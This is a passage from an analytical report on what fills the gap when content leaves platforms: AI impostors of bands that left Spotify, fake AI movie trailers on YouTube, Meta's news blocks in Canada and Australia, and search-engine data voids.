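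One band's case can't show how often artists who leave Spotify are imitated, and this case made the news partly because it was so ironic. An AI clone of a band that had stayed would have drawn less coverage, so press reports will tend to overstate the link between leaving and being imitated. Moderelli names other artists who left, including Massive Attack, Deerhoof, Xiu Xiu and Godspeed You! Black Emperor. A proper test would count each artist's impostors before and after departure, and count them over the same periods for artists of similar size and style who stayed. Sony's figure of 135,000 can't be used for that comparison because it is a total for a huge catalogue, with no number of artists or time period given.

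Universal Music Group's absence from TikTok from February to May 2024 offers a better test of whether withdrawal attracts fakes. A very large number of artists left at once over a licensing dispute and later came back, while artists on other labels stayed. If withdrawal attracts fakes, fakes of Universal's artists should have increased in February relative to fakes of other labels' artists, and dropped back after May. The comparison matters because Universal was already complaining about AI-generated recordings before it left. The count would also have to separate imitations from copies, such as sped-up or otherwise altered uploads of the original recordings.

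### Spotify's rules, before and after

King Lizard Wizard appeared weeks after Spotify tightened its rules. In September 2025 Spotify announced that it would allow imitations of an artist's voice only with that artist's permission. It promised to work with distributors to stop people delivering music to other artists' profiles, and to let artists report such music before release. It also announced a filter that would tag spam uploads and stop recommending them, which it would introduce cautiously to avoid punishing the wrong people. Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in the previous twelve months.

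Little of this fit the case of King Lizard Wizard. The account had its own profile, so no songs had gone to the wrong one. Spotify aimed the spam filter at tactics such as mass uploads, duplicates and very short tracks, and a five-song release isn't a mass upload. Spotify's *Music that impersonates another artist's voice* says the company needs a claim from the artist or a representative to apply the voice rule, because it can't tell by itself whether the artist agreed. A band that has left would therefore have to keep checking Spotify for imitations.

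On 24 March 2026, Spotify launched Artist Profile Protection, which lets artists review releases that carry their name. According to Gadget Hacks' *Spotify's Artist Release Approval Feature Explained*, a release at first stayed off the profile if the artist didn't respond. Spotify has since reversed that default, so a release now goes live unless the artist objects, except for a small test group that has the stricter setting. The tool wouldn't have caught King Lizard Wizard under either default, because the name differed from the band's. Mackenzie was credited as composer, but the tool covers composer credits only for classical releases.

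In August Spotify announced a badge for "AI Personas", profiles whose public identity appears to be an AI-generated person. By default, Spotify leaves these profiles out of editorial and algorithmic recommendations unless a listener follows them. The badge doesn't rely on the uploader's honesty, since Spotify's staff can apply it themselves. But it covers only the artist's identity, while Deezer's tags record how the music was made. Spotify is starting with profiles above a certain audience size and looks for names and photorealistic images that suggest a human who doesn't exist. Reports on King Lizard Wizard mention AI-looking cover art, which may not have qualified the profile for the badge, and a human impostor wouldn't qualify either.

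McNeal (2026) reports in *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* that Spotify removed more than 50 million AI "slop" and spam tracks from its recommendations in the year to October 2026. The company planned to offer Artist Profile Protection to all artists by the end of 2026. But Holt (2026) points out in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* that Spotify may not have deleted those 50 million tracks. A track kept out of Release Radar can still be on the service when someone searches for a band that has left.

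## Fake film trailers on YouTube

When a studio announces a film, people start searching for a trailer that doesn't exist yet. The studio usually releases one later, whereas King Gizzard's albums stayed off Spotify, so we can see here whether a fake keeps its place once the real trailer is available.

In July 2024, Marvel announced the title of *The Fantastic Four: First Steps*, due in cinemas a year later, and showed a teaser to the audience at Comic-Con, a fan convention in San Diego. Production began only late that month. On 4 August, a YouTube channel called Screen Culture posted a fake trailer with a thumbnail that closely resembled Marvel's Comic-Con style. ComingSoon's *Why Do Fans Think The Fantastic Four* reports that the fake had 1,794,127 views when a genuine trailer was still months away.

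Another channel, KH Studio, did the same with *Avatar: Fire and Ash*, using a trailer that contained no footage from the film. The trailer went up in January 2025 and had 3.5 million views before the official one came out, according to Fast Company's *YouTube is Cracking Down on Fake Movie Trailers*.

### How the channels made their trailers

According to Heise's *YouTube bans two popular channels over AI-generated fake trailers*, Screen Culture was based in India and KH Studio in Georgia, and together they had more than two million subscribers. Screen Culture's founder, Nikhil Chaudhari, employed about twelve people, who combined clips from official trailers with AI-generated images. PetaPixel's *How Movie Studios Cash In on Fake AI Movie ‘Trailers’ on YouTube* lists the image generator Midjourney and the voice generator ElevenLabs among the tools.

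Paste's *YouTube May Finally Be Cracking Down on the Blight of Fake Movie* analyzes a fake trailer for a *Legend of Zelda* film whose makers hadn't announced a cast. The film supposedly starred Tom Holland and Anya Taylor-Joy, and the trailer included real shots of Taylor-Joy from *The Northman* and of a giant eagle from *The Rings of Power*. Real footage of an actor presumably makes the generated shots around it easier to believe.

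Screen Culture had a dozen people to pay, so its fake trailers must have cost far more than $2 each, which made advertising revenue important. According to Engadget's *Movie studios have been making serious money from AI slop on YouTube*, the channel still produced 1,800 videos, or about five a week since it started in 2018.

Many of these were versions of the same trailer. Screen Culture made 23 for *The Fantastic Four*, and 9to5Google's *YouTube punishes major fake movie trailer channels by disabling ad revenue* found six for Marvel's *Thunderbolts* within a month. Heise writes that the team deliberately exploited YouTube's algorithm, but doesn't explain how the repetition helped. Each upload may take another slot on the results page, seem to offer something new to people who saw the last one, and give the channel another chance at a high ranking score. If each version had an independent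 10% chance of ranking above the official trailer, there would be a 91% chance that at least one of 23 did. Versions of one trailer probably succeed or fail together to some extent, so the real benefit would be smaller.

### Search rank once the official trailer exists

Deadline, a Hollywood trade publication, investigated the two channels in March 2025 and found that some of the 23 *Fantastic Four* fakes appeared above the official trailer in search results. Later articles differ on how common this was. PetaPixel writes that Screen Culture's trailers "often" rank above official ones, while Fast Company writes that they "occasionally" do. Neither gives a count.

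Other journalists' observations are also mixed. The A.V. Club's *Studios are reportedly profiting off of fake AI trailers on YouTube* describes a search for the new *Superman* film in which the only video in Google's overview section was a Screen Culture fake titled "Trailer 3", although an official teaser existed. But Film Stories' *YouTube has deleted two major channels which specialised in fake film trailers* mentions a fake trailer for the series *Alien: Earth* that appeared below the real one. Paste found fakes near the top of Google's results particularly for films with no genuine footage yet, which suggests that fakes usually rank lower once a real trailer exists.

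A fake trailer may stay above the official one because it was published first. By the time the studio releases its trailer, the fake has months of views, likes and comments, and a ranking system that counts past engagement would favour the fake. Fast Company similarly links ranking to views, saying that people watch Screen Culture's trailers so often that they sometimes outrank real ones.

ComingSoon's figure is good evidence of a head start, but there is little evidence that the head start caused the later ranking. The accounts of Deadline's investigation don't say which of the 23 versions outranked the official trailer, when Screen Culture uploaded them or how long they stayed ahead. A version uploaded after the official trailer would have had no head start.

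A fake trailer's lead in total views also shouldn't last long for a major film. Suppose that YouTube ranked trailers by total views alone, and that the fake stopped gaining any. An official trailer with 500,000 views a day would pass the fake's 1.79 million on the fourth day. One with 20,000 views a day would take about three months. An early fake would therefore be a more lasting problem for a small film, if anyone made one.

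Other explanations fit the same reports. Screen Culture had 1.4 million subscribers, who could quickly give any new upload many views. A title like "Trailer 3" matches searches for a trailer that the studio hasn't released. Each official release may therefore lead people to search for the next trailer before it exists, and a fake that ranks for those searches isn't keeping a position it held earlier.

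YouTube could tell these explanations apart by comparing fakes that one channel uploaded shortly before an official trailer with similar ones it uploaded shortly after. If the earlier fakes ranked higher than the later ones for weeks, the head start would be the likely reason. The early-entrant advantage is a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody seems to have tested it.

### Who earned money from the fakes

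Channels in YouTube's Partner Program receive part of the advertising revenue from their videos. This revenue is the payment in the entry condition, and the large audience made it worth pursuing. Estimates of the two channels' combined views range from over one billion to over two billion.

The studios could have stopped much of this through copyright strikes, because the fakes used their footage and three strikes within 90 days can get a channel banned. Instead, some studios asked YouTube to send them the advertising revenue. In emails that Deadline saw, Warner Bros. Discovery claimed the revenue from fakes of *House of the Dragon* and *Superman*, whose director, James Gunn, had reacted to one of the fakes with vomiting emojis. Sony did the same for *Spider-Man* and *Kraven the Hunter*, and Paramount for *Gladiator II*.

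All three studios declined to explain their choice. The money can't have been the whole reason, since Deadline called it paltry by the studios' standards. The studios may also have wanted publicity. The A.V. Club cites a Variety report that some Hollywood executives think pirated clips encourage young people to buy tickets, and Chaudhari argued that his trailers promoted the films. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA called the studios' conduct a "race to the bottom".

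Such a claim removes the faker's payment for one video but leaves the video in the candidate set, so it can still mislead people. According to PetaPixel, the studios also made these claims inconsistently, so other fakes could still earn money for the channel. A studio that collects the revenue benefits from every view of the fake, whereas King Gizzard had no financial stake in its imitators.

YouTube keeps a share of the advertising revenue whether the rest goes to a channel or a studio, so redirecting the money gave it no direct financial reason to remove the fake trailers. The coverage doesn't include how much YouTube earned from them.

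### Suspension, return and termination

YouTube suspended both channels from the Partner Program two days after Deadline's report, according to Tubefilter's *Hollywood studios were claiming AdSense revenue from YouTube’s deluge of AI slop* (2025). YouTube spokesman Jack Malon told Fast Company that YouTube doesn't pay for videos whose metadata, such as a title claiming an official affiliation, deceives viewers about their content. He said the suspensions had nothing to do with copyright. They didn't depend on the use of AI either, so a fake edited by hand would have broken the same rule.

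The loss of revenue led KH Studio to change the descriptions of some videos from "first trailer" to "concept trailer" within days. But both channels kept uploading, and nothing suggests that the suspension lowered their videos' ranking in search results.

In May, YouTube also cut off revenue to Screen Trailers and Royal Trailer, two smaller channels run by the same people. PetaPixel's *YouTube Takes Action Against Fake AI-Generated Movie Trailers* (2025) quotes YouTube's explanation that a suspension applies to every channel a creator owns or operates. TechSpot found that most of the newer trailers had "concept" in their titles by then, although one from April was billed as a "Leaked Trailer" for *Avengers: Doomsday*.

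By the entry calculation, a faker who earns nothing should stop. The channels probably carried on because they expected the payments to resume. They could appeal, and YouTube readmitted them after they corrected their labels. A creator who expects to return has a reason to keep uploading during a suspension, because new videos help keep the audience.

Malon says in TheWrap's *YouTube Terminates 2 Channels Over Fake AI Movie Trailers* that the two channels "reverted to clear violations" of the rules on spam and misleading metadata once they were earning again. YouTube terminated both in December 2025. Heise adds that the operators sometimes removed a video's label after the video became popular. A check at upload would have missed this because the video was correctly labelled then.

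Withholding money therefore seems to have improved the labels only while the channels were trying to get it back. An unlabelled fake attracts people who want the real trailer as well as people who enjoy concept trailers, so dropping the label became profitable as soon as YouTube resumed paying for views from both groups. Only terminating the channels removed the videos from search results.

Pressure from Disney may also have influenced YouTube's decision to act in December. A week earlier, Google had taken down dozens of AI-generated videos of Disney characters after Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter, and the two channels often made trailers for Disney films. But YouTube didn't mention Disney in its stated reason, and the timing doesn't prove a connection.

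### Whether other channels took over

Many smaller channels were already making fake trailers. In spring 2025, Fast Company named Skynet Studios, Blend FX and Dynatic Films, among others. After the terminations, Film Stories listed Macam Studios, Teaser Tube and CineStorm Studios, which had all recently published trailers for *Fast X: Part 2*, a film that Film Stories believed nobody had written yet. Most of those videos had "concept" or "fan trailer" in the title. The remaining channels that Heise found had tens or hundreds of thousands of subscribers.

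There is little evidence from 2026. Fakes were still familiar in November, when Grumiaux (2026), in *Avengers Doomsday*, discussed why a shot in the real *Avengers: Doomsday* trailer looked like the AI-generated imitations, and pointed to the lighting, sets and visual effects. If real trailers now look generated, viewers have lost one way of spotting a fake. But the resemblance doesn't show who makes the imitations or how they rank, and there seems to be no count of fakes in search results before and after the terminations.

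The effect of a ban should depend on what other videos are available to rank. If a studio has already released its trailer, removing a fake that outranks it can put the real one on top, but if no official trailer exists, the next fake may move up instead. The terminations therefore probably helped most with films that already had an official trailer, and least in the months after a film was announced, when most of the search results came from these channels.

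### Concept trailers that people want

Fans made trailers long before AI video generators existed. *Fake and fan film trailers as incarnations of audience anticipation and desire* discusses a 2006 recut of *The Shining* and the *Twilight* trailers that fans edited before the film and its official trailer came out. Paste recalls *Titanic 2: Jack's Back*, in which Leonardo DiCaprio's character thaws out of the ice and escapes into New York. Hardly anyone could have mistaken it for a real film. *Inside the strange, enthusiastic world of YouTube's fake trailer community* (MacNeill, 2023) describes editors who spent hours on concept trailers, "delighting and duping fans".

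KH Studio's founder made a similar defence, saying that the goal was "to explore creative possibilities – not to misrepresent real releases". Some of the channel's trailers support this. They were for films that no studio was going to release, such as *Interstellar 2*, so they couldn't take views from an official trailer. Viewers who know that no such film is coming and enjoy the trailer aren't harmed by it.

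People tricked into watching a fake trailer when they wanted something else lose a few minutes. They may also get a false idea of the film, or stop looking for the real trailer because they think they have seen it. One of the *Superman* fakes fooled a French television station. Chaudhari replied "What's the harm?" when asked about viewers who fall for his trailers.

How the channels labelled their videos is the best evidence against the defence. Fast Company found their disclaimers underneath the view count and a mass of hashtags, where viewers would see them only after clicking. If nearly everyone had come for a concept trailer, a clear label would have lost the channels few views, and the operators would have had little reason to drop it after a suspension. Some of Screen Culture's 1.4 million subscribers surely knew what they were getting, but the operators apparently valued the views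 from people who didn't know enough to risk losing their channels.

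## Facebook and Instagram in Canada after news was blocked

Meta has kept nearly all news off Facebook and Instagram in Canada since August 2023. Hundreds of outlets disappeared from the two platforms at about the same time, whereas the King Gizzard case involved one band. The block has also lasted longer than the usual wait for a film trailer, which is a matter of months. Researchers were already collecting data when the block began, so if feeds tend to replace missing originals with fakes, there should be some sign of it here.

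Canada's Online News Act became law in June 2023 and requires large platforms to negotiate payments to news organisations. *Old News, New Reality* (2024), a report by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research project based at McGill University, explains that only Google and Meta fell under the Act. Google agreed to pay $100 million a year in return for an exemption. Meta refused to pay, and by 9 August 2023 it had blocked both Canadian and foreign news for users in Canada.

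Where someone has posted a news link, Canadian users see a notice that attributes the missing content to Canadian legislation. But the feed leaves no gaps where the missing articles would have been, because the next item moves up. A year after the block began, only 22% of Canadians knew about it.

People scrolling through Facebook rarely look for a particular newspaper, so a fake news story has to outrank everything else the feed could show, including relatives' holiday photos. Substitution should therefore be less likely than when someone searches for a band that is missing from a platform.

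Canadians' demand for news on Facebook and Instagram clearly didn't collapse after the block. According to the Reuters Institute's *In Canada's battle with Big Tech*, 29% used Facebook for news in 2023 and 10% used Instagram. In a survey of 2,127 Canadians in March 2024, seven months into the block, 25% used Facebook for news and 12% used Instagram. The two surveys used different questions, so the small changes mean little.

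### Outlets, influencers and groups

The main study of the block's first months is *When journalism is turned off*, by Parker, Park and colleagues (2024). They collected Facebook posts from June to December 2023 through CrowdTangle, a data tool Meta then offered to researchers, and compared average activity before and after the block. They followed 987 news outlets, 183 pages they called "influencers", and 589 public groups about politics or local communities.

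Engagement with national outlets fell by 64%, and with local outlets by 85%. Almost half of the local outlets had stopped posting on Facebook by the end of September. Canadians' engagement probably fell further than these figures, since some of the remaining engagement seems to have come from readers abroad, and Meta had missed a few outlets when it blocked news.

The influencer pages belonged to politicians, advocacy groups, commentators and content creators who often posted about Canadian affairs. They were the most obvious genuine alternatives, and the researchers thought they might gain, but they had no measurable increase. Jeff Ballingall, who runs the right-wing page Canada Proud, reported a surge in clicks in Reuters' *When Facebook blocks news, studies show the political risks that follow* (2024). One page can grow while the total for 183 pages stays flat, but his account doesn't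 show that the block caused the growth.

The groups had all shared Canadian news links more than ten times in the two months before the block, so it should have affected them more than most. Yet the number of posts and the average reactions per post stayed the same. Parker and colleagues suspected that a few enthusiasts might be posting more and making up for people who had left, so they counted the individual posters in 60 of the groups. That number hadn't changed much either.

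This design's weakness is its lack of a comparison group outside Canada. The researchers used the influencer pages as a rough control, but admit that two effects could have cancelled out, since some users may have turned to these pages for news while others lost interest in politics. Meta may also have been showing political pages to fewer people. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes a longer decline in news visibility that overlaps with the block. A gradual decline can't easily explain the sudden loss of most engagement in August 2023, but it could hide a modest gain by influencers.

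The one-year report reduces the seasonal problem by comparing late May and June 2023 with the same weeks of 2024. Canadian outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram combined, and 43% across five platforms. The Media Ecosystem Observatory looked for a shift towards politicians' accounts or towards news outlets on other platforms, and found no evidence of either. It nevertheless writes in its summary that Canadians now learn about politics through a "more biased and less factual lens". That may be true, but the report includes no measure of bias or accuracy, and the Observatory writes in its analysis that there was no massive surge in misinformed discussion.

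Some of the gap seems to have stayed empty, which can do serious harm even if no convincing fake appears. When wildfires spread in northern Canada soon after the block began, local outlets couldn't use Facebook to share safety orders as they had in earlier years. Parker and colleagues cite reporting that government accounts, which were still visible, didn't reach people in small communities effectively or do enough to counter false information.

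### Screenshots in place of links

The groups stayed active partly because their members got around the block by posting screenshots of news stories. Parker and colleagues used image-recognition software to find screenshots of Canadian news stories among 45,033 images from the sample of 60 groups. Posts with such screenshots rose from about 19 per week before the block to 68 per week after it. Other kinds of screenshot didn't increase in the same way, so the block is the likely cause.

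Posts linking to Canadian news fell by about 192 a week, while screenshots rose by only roughly a quarter of that number. But total reactions to the screenshots matched the earlier total for links. If almost all the links disappeared, a typical screenshot got nearly three times as many reactions as a typical link had.

There are several possible reasons. People may bother to copy only the most interesting stories. Facebook's ranking system may favour images over links. Or the same number of interested readers may have had fewer news posts to react to. The study can't separate these explanations, and only the second would mean that ranking helped the copies.

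Screenshots of news articles are copies, not synthetic substitutes, but they don't bring visits to the newspaper's website. The study's lead author, Sara Parker, says in Nieman Lab's *Screenshots are one big winner of Meta's news ban in Canada* (2024) that people often shared just the headline and a key paragraph, and that most of the articles came from larger national outlets. So screenshots did the least for local news, which had lost the most engagement.

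Taylor Owen, who also co-wrote the study, was gloomier, telling Reuters that memes were replacing the news in political groups. The published study supports this less than the screenshot explanation, because it tracks images that its software identified as showing news articles and doesn't report a count of memes. The software may have misclassified some images, and the study gives no error rate.

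Some users also got around the block by changing a web address slightly so that Facebook wouldn't recognise it, then telling readers how to correct it. Others linked to an outlet's post on X. By July 2024, 36% of people using Meta's platforms in Canada said they had seen news content or links there in the previous six months. The block made genuine news scarce but didn't remove it completely, which left less of a gap for fakes to fill.

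### Misinformation links and the NewsGuard figures

Parker and colleagues also checked whether members of the 244 political groups had begun sharing less reliable material. They used a list of known misinformation websites from the Global Disinformation Index, an organisation that rates news sites. Before the block, 5,612 of 198,587 links (2.8%) went to these sites. Afterwards, 5,306 of 379,202 links (1.4%) did.

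The raw counts of misinformation links before and after the block are almost equal, but the period after the block was about twice as long. Per day, misinformation links fell from roughly 81 to 37, while links of all kinds fell only from about 2,900 to 2,600. So the drop in misinformation's share of links isn't just the result of a larger total. If anything, removing links to real news should have raised that share.

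Pehlivan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch*, call the result counterintuitive and suggest that users' behaviour or Facebook's moderation had changed. Users may have thought of the misinformation sites as news and assumed that they couldn't share them. A simpler possibility is that Meta did block some of these sites along with the newspapers, since a site that publishes false stories can look like a news site. Meta's definition of news doesn't follow quality closely. For example, Meta left the popular Canadian site Narcity unblocked because it didn't classify the site's content as news. Nobody seems to have published a check of which sites on the misinformation list Meta blocked.

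The count also covers only links to listed websites, so it would miss a false claim in a meme, a video or a generated image. People were moving from links to images at the time. The finding is good evidence that misinformation links did not increase sharply, but weak evidence about misinformation in general.

A study for Reuters by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of websites, seemed to find the opposite. It found that the proportion of likes, comments and shares going to "unreliable" sources in Canada rose from 2.2% in the 90 days before the block to 6.9% in the 90 days after.

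The share of engagement that goes to unreliable sources can triple even if engagement with them doesn't grow. If 22 of 1,000 engagements before the block were with unreliable sources, and that number stayed the same, their share would rise from 2.2% to 6.9% once the total fell to about 319. Engagements with reliable sources would have fallen from 978 to 297, or by 70%. That is plausible, since Parker and colleagues measured drops of 64% for national outlets and 85% for local ones.

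The same sum shows what must have happened to unreliable sources for each possible fall in reliable engagement:

| Fall in engagement with reliable sources | Change in engagement with unreliable sources that gives a 6.9% share |
|---|---|
| 64% | 19% increase |
| 70% | almost none |
| 85% | 51% decrease |

NewsGuard's figures are thus compatible with modest growth, no growth, or a steep decline in unreliable content. The totals behind the percentages would show which of these happened, but Reuters doesn't give them. The calculation also mixes two datasets, because the outlets that Parker's team followed aren't necessarily the sources that NewsGuard rated as reliable.

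The two studies don't really conflict, since one measured links posted by group members and the other measured reactions to sources. Neither shows how the ranking system handled the items it had. NewsGuard's result still matters because a reader who saw the same few false stories as before would have seen far fewer accurate ones to set against them.

### Australia's week without news

Facebook had blocked news once before, in Australia, where the government was planning a similar payment law. The block began on 18 February 2021, and five days later Facebook agreed to restore news after the government offered changes. *Facebook's news ban and its effect on online conspiracy communities* (Thomas, 2021) compared the 50 Australian Facebook posts about vaccines that drew the most engagement in the week before the block with the top 50 during it.

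| Type of page behind the top posts | Week before | During the block |
|---|---|---|
| News media | 29 | 0 |
| Politicians and parties | 12 | 21 |
| Government | 1 | 14 |
| Conspiracy | 3 | 6 |

The number of conspiracy pages in the top 50 doubled, but Thomas warns against concluding that their activity had doubled, and saw no sign of major growth in conspiracy communities. With the news pages gone, posts that previously ranked too low could enter the top 50. Excluding news pages, the share of conspiracy pages fell slightly, from 19% before the block (3 of 16) to 15% during it (6 of 41). These numbers are very small, and Australia's vaccination programme started the same week, which probably explains much of the increase in government posts. Still, politicians and government departments took most of the places that news had left.

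The conspiracy groups did benefit in a way the table doesn't show. They filled Facebook with videos of anti-vaccine protests that weekend and exaggerated the turnout, while journalists couldn't post their reports there. The block also stopped Australians from sharing many fact-checks. A false story may do more damage when news reports and fact-checks are missing, even if its ranking doesn't change.

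Yu Song and Puneet Manchanda later tried to estimate the effects of the Australian block on the rest of Facebook. According to MediaPost's *Seven-Day Drought*, they found that engagement with non-news posts fell by 10.7% and that people produced 8.8% fewer of them. Facebook lost 4.3% of its advertising revenue. The drop in engagement resembles the finding from Twitch that a star's exit reduced viewing of similar channels. If news gives people something to talk about, removing it shrinks the audience for everything else, including fakes.

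Facebook's Australian block also took down pages belonging to charities, community groups, and weather and health services, so some people who wanted to post material other than news couldn't. This may explain part of the fall. The block also lasted only a week, and users might have returned to their old habits if it had gone on longer.

Meta has consistently said that news has no economic value to its business. It told Reuters that the Canadian research confirmed its view that people keep coming to Facebook and Instagram without news. It added that Canadians could still find authoritative information there from a range of sources, and that it remained committed to stopping misinformation. The steady activity in Canadian groups supports Meta's view that users keep coming, but the Australian revenue estimate suggests that news does have economic value to the company. Even so, a company might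 sensibly accept a 4.3% loss if it expected to pay publishers more than that.

If engagement stays steady after news is withdrawn, a system that maximises engagement gets no signal to change what it shows, however much less informed its users become.

### Fake videos in the 2025 election

Canada held its first federal election under the block in April 2025, when AI tools could already produce convincing videos of politicians. Taylor Owen told the US radio programme Marketplace that fake images and videos of the party leaders were widespread. He blamed both the absence of news and Meta's decision to scale back its moderation. These changes overlapped, so the election alone can't show how much either contributed.

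Most of the fakes Marketplace describes were cryptocurrency scams rather than political messages. In one, an AI-altered Mark Carney, the Liberal leader who won the election, promoted a fake investment programme. People who watch this aren't necessarily looking for news, and the scammer wants their money more than their attention.

The effect of the news block on such a video depends greatly on whether it reaches people as an advertisement or as a recommendation. A scammer who buys an advertisement pays for exposure, so the video doesn't have to attract more engagement than ordinary posts to be shown. The scammer's income comes from victims rather than from a platform's payment per view, and the costs include the advertising. Removing newspapers from the feed doesn't directly change either the income or the costs. If the video spreads as an ordinary post, the ranking system determines how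 many people see it, and it is then relevant to ask whether the video filled space left by the news.

An advertisement made to look like a report from CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, would come much closer to a synthetic substitute for news. It would imitate a source that users can no longer see on Facebook, and few of them would have reason to suspect it. In a January 2026 survey, only 41% of Facebook users knew that news outlets couldn't publish there, and 30% believed that they could. But even a perfect imitation of CBC would show that advertising checks had failed, not that Facebook's recommendations favour fakes. Meta had measures for the election to direct voters to reliable information and limit misleading AI content, but Marketplace doesn't report how many fakes those measures caught.

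A comparison with countries where Facebook still carried news would help test whether the Canadian block is responsible for the scam videos of politicians. If the videos were just as common there, looser moderation and cheaper AI tools would be better explanations.

### AI-generated posts in Canadian feeds

*The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the January 2026 survey of 1,518 people and analyses nearly nine million posts that 856 Canadian news organisations made on six platforms between 2023 and 2025. About a third of respondents said they saw posts about politics and current affairs from traditional media in their feeds often or very often. AI-generated posts on these subjects were nearly as common, but 74% of those who had come across them wanted fewer. Platforms could take such preferences into account when they rank posts.

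The survey can't show that AI content filled the space left by the news Meta removed. Lavigne and colleagues asked about "your social media feed" in general, which includes TikTok, YouTube and X, where news outlets can still post. That is presumably one reason traditional media ranked first. The researchers also asked only once, more than two years after the block began, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. AI generators became much better and cheaper in those years, and AI posts would surely have increased in Canada even without the block.

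The answers also depend on people recognising AI content, as they did in Deezer's survey of music listeners. Some respondents will have missed generated posts that looked real, and others may have mistaken ordinary editing for AI. Those who disliked AI content were judging the posts they had identified as AI-made.

The survey also asked respondents how far they would consider various kinds of post about a major event to be "news". People who often saw influencers' posts were more likely to count them as news, but most people refused to count AI-generated content however often they saw it. Posts that people know are AI-generated are apparently a poor substitute for journalism, but fakes that hide their origin don't face the same resistance.

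To test whether the block increased AI content, researchers would need data for each platform from before and after August 2023, both in Canada and in a similar country without a block, such as Britain. The block could be responsible if AI posts grew faster on Canadian Facebook than on both Canadian TikTok and British Facebook.

Lavigne and colleagues also looked at who attracts attention during major news events. They used software to find 135 such events between 2023 and 2025, then compared likes on posts from news organisations and political influencers. Unlike the 2023 study, this comparison does not count politicians as influencers.

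| Platform | Did Meta block news there? | News organisations' share of likes | Influencers' share of likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | No | 88% | 12% |
| YouTube | No | 68% | 32% |
| Instagram | Yes | 16% | 84% |
| X | No | 11% | 89% |
| Bluesky | No | 3% | 97% |

Influencers did even better than on Instagram on X and Bluesky, where news wasn't blocked and outlets posted more often than influencers did. The Instagram figure alone is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that influencers replaced blocked newspapers. The block must have reduced the news share on Instagram, since outlets could hardly reach Canadians there. But it is unclear how large that share would have been without the block, because the figures for the other four platforms range from 3% to 88%.

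Likes aren't the same as views, and total likes partly reflect how much each side posts. On YouTube, influencers received about four times as many likes per post as news organisations, but news organisations received more likes in total because they published about nine times as much. On TikTok, news organisations received more likes both in total and per post, with about 15,800 per post compared with 2,700 for influencers. So a feed that responds to engagement doesn't always displace journalism when journalists post videos that people like.

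Influencers are mostly real people giving their opinions, so in the categories used so far they would count as genuine, though imperfect, alternatives. Lavigne and colleagues had a language model classify the transcripts of about 160,000 political videos from TikTok and YouTube. About 76% of the influencers' material made claims without naming any source, and only 29% of it was reporting. For news organisations, the figures were 31% and 80%. Someone who wants to know what the government has just announced may therefore get a strong opinion about the announcement and little else. An opinion article in Policy Options argues that short videos and influencer commentary have widely replaced reported news. This could well be true of what Canadians now watch, but the 2023 Facebook data showed no gain for influencers when the block began, so a slower shift in habits across all platforms seems a more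 likely cause than the block.

### What a return of news could show

The block was still in force in early December 2026 but may end soon. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, reports that Rachel Curran, Meta Canada's director of public policy, told Politico the company hoped to restore news by the end of the year. She expected trade talks between Canada and the United States to resolve the dispute. Heer suspects that the statement was meant to pressure the Canadian government.

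Politico later reported that the two sides had been close to a deal before the trade talks collapsed in August. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026), Meta would have stopped blocking news and sought commercial agreements with publishers in return for an exemption from the Act. The culture minister, Marc Miller, refused to discuss the talks. The trade union Unifor objected to any such exemption in *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter to Miller dated 2 December.

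If news returns to Facebook and Instagram, researchers would have a second chance to measure what replaced it. Any AI-generated or unreliable posts that took its place should lose exposure there, relative to other platforms, once they compete with real articles again. The January 2026 survey came too late to be a baseline for the block, but it could be a rough baseline for measuring what changes when the block ends.

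Outside researchers would struggle to see what is happening on Facebook. The Canadian team's Facebook data end in August 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle. Meta's replacement works only inside a restricted environment, which Pehlivan and colleagues couldn't connect to their own system. Media researcher Axel Bruns made a similar complaint during the Australian block, saying in ABC News' *Facebook's news ban 'experiment' is almost over. Here's what we've learnt* that Australians were part of an experiment whose detailed data only Facebook could see.

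## Web searches and AI answers where little reliable material exists

Search engines are easier to study from outside than Facebook's feed because anyone can enter a query and record the results. Researchers have done this to examine data voids, which are queries for which little or no reliable material exists. A search engine handling such a query is in much the same position as Spotify after King Gizzard left.

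### Why rare queries bring up weak pages

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, and the researcher danah boyd introduced the idea of data voids in 2018. They place queries on a scale. At one end are words like "basketball", which match a practically endless supply of pages. At the other end are random strings of letters, which return nothing because no page contains them. Data voids are the queries in between that match a few pages. The search engine shows those pages because they match, however poor they are.

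A rare query gives a search engine few pages to compare and few earlier searches to learn from. Golebiewski and boyd's example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of pages that services such as AccuWeather and City-Data generate automatically for every town in the country. Bing recorded so few searches for the name in February 2018 that the two researchers suspected they had made them all themselves. They thought a new page could fairly easily reach the first page of results, which matters most because fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second.

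Software was therefore filling data voids well before language models could write articles. Like the $2 fake, the pages about Harrold-Oklaunion cost so little to make that a tiny audience was enough to justify making them, though they weren't fakes.

Removing bad pages doesn't solve the problem, according to Golebiewski and boyd, because new ones can take their place unless somebody writes something better.

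### Five kinds of data void

Golebiewski and boyd listed three types of data void in 2018 and five in a 2019 edition of their report. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) summarises the five types and adapts them to AI search.

| Type | How the void arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search for a place or person before reporters have established the facts | "Sutherland Springs", after a mass shooting there in 2017 |
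| Strategic new terms | Someone coins a phrase, publishes pages about it and encourages people to look it up | "Crisis actors", after mass shootings |
| Outdated terms | Reliable authors stop using a term while people still search for it | "Social justice", which hostile writers redefined |
| Fragmented concepts | Different groups use different words for one thing, so each wording leads to different pages | "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" |
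| Problematic queries | The question contains a false or hateful premise that reliable authors seldom address | "Did the Holocaust happen?" |

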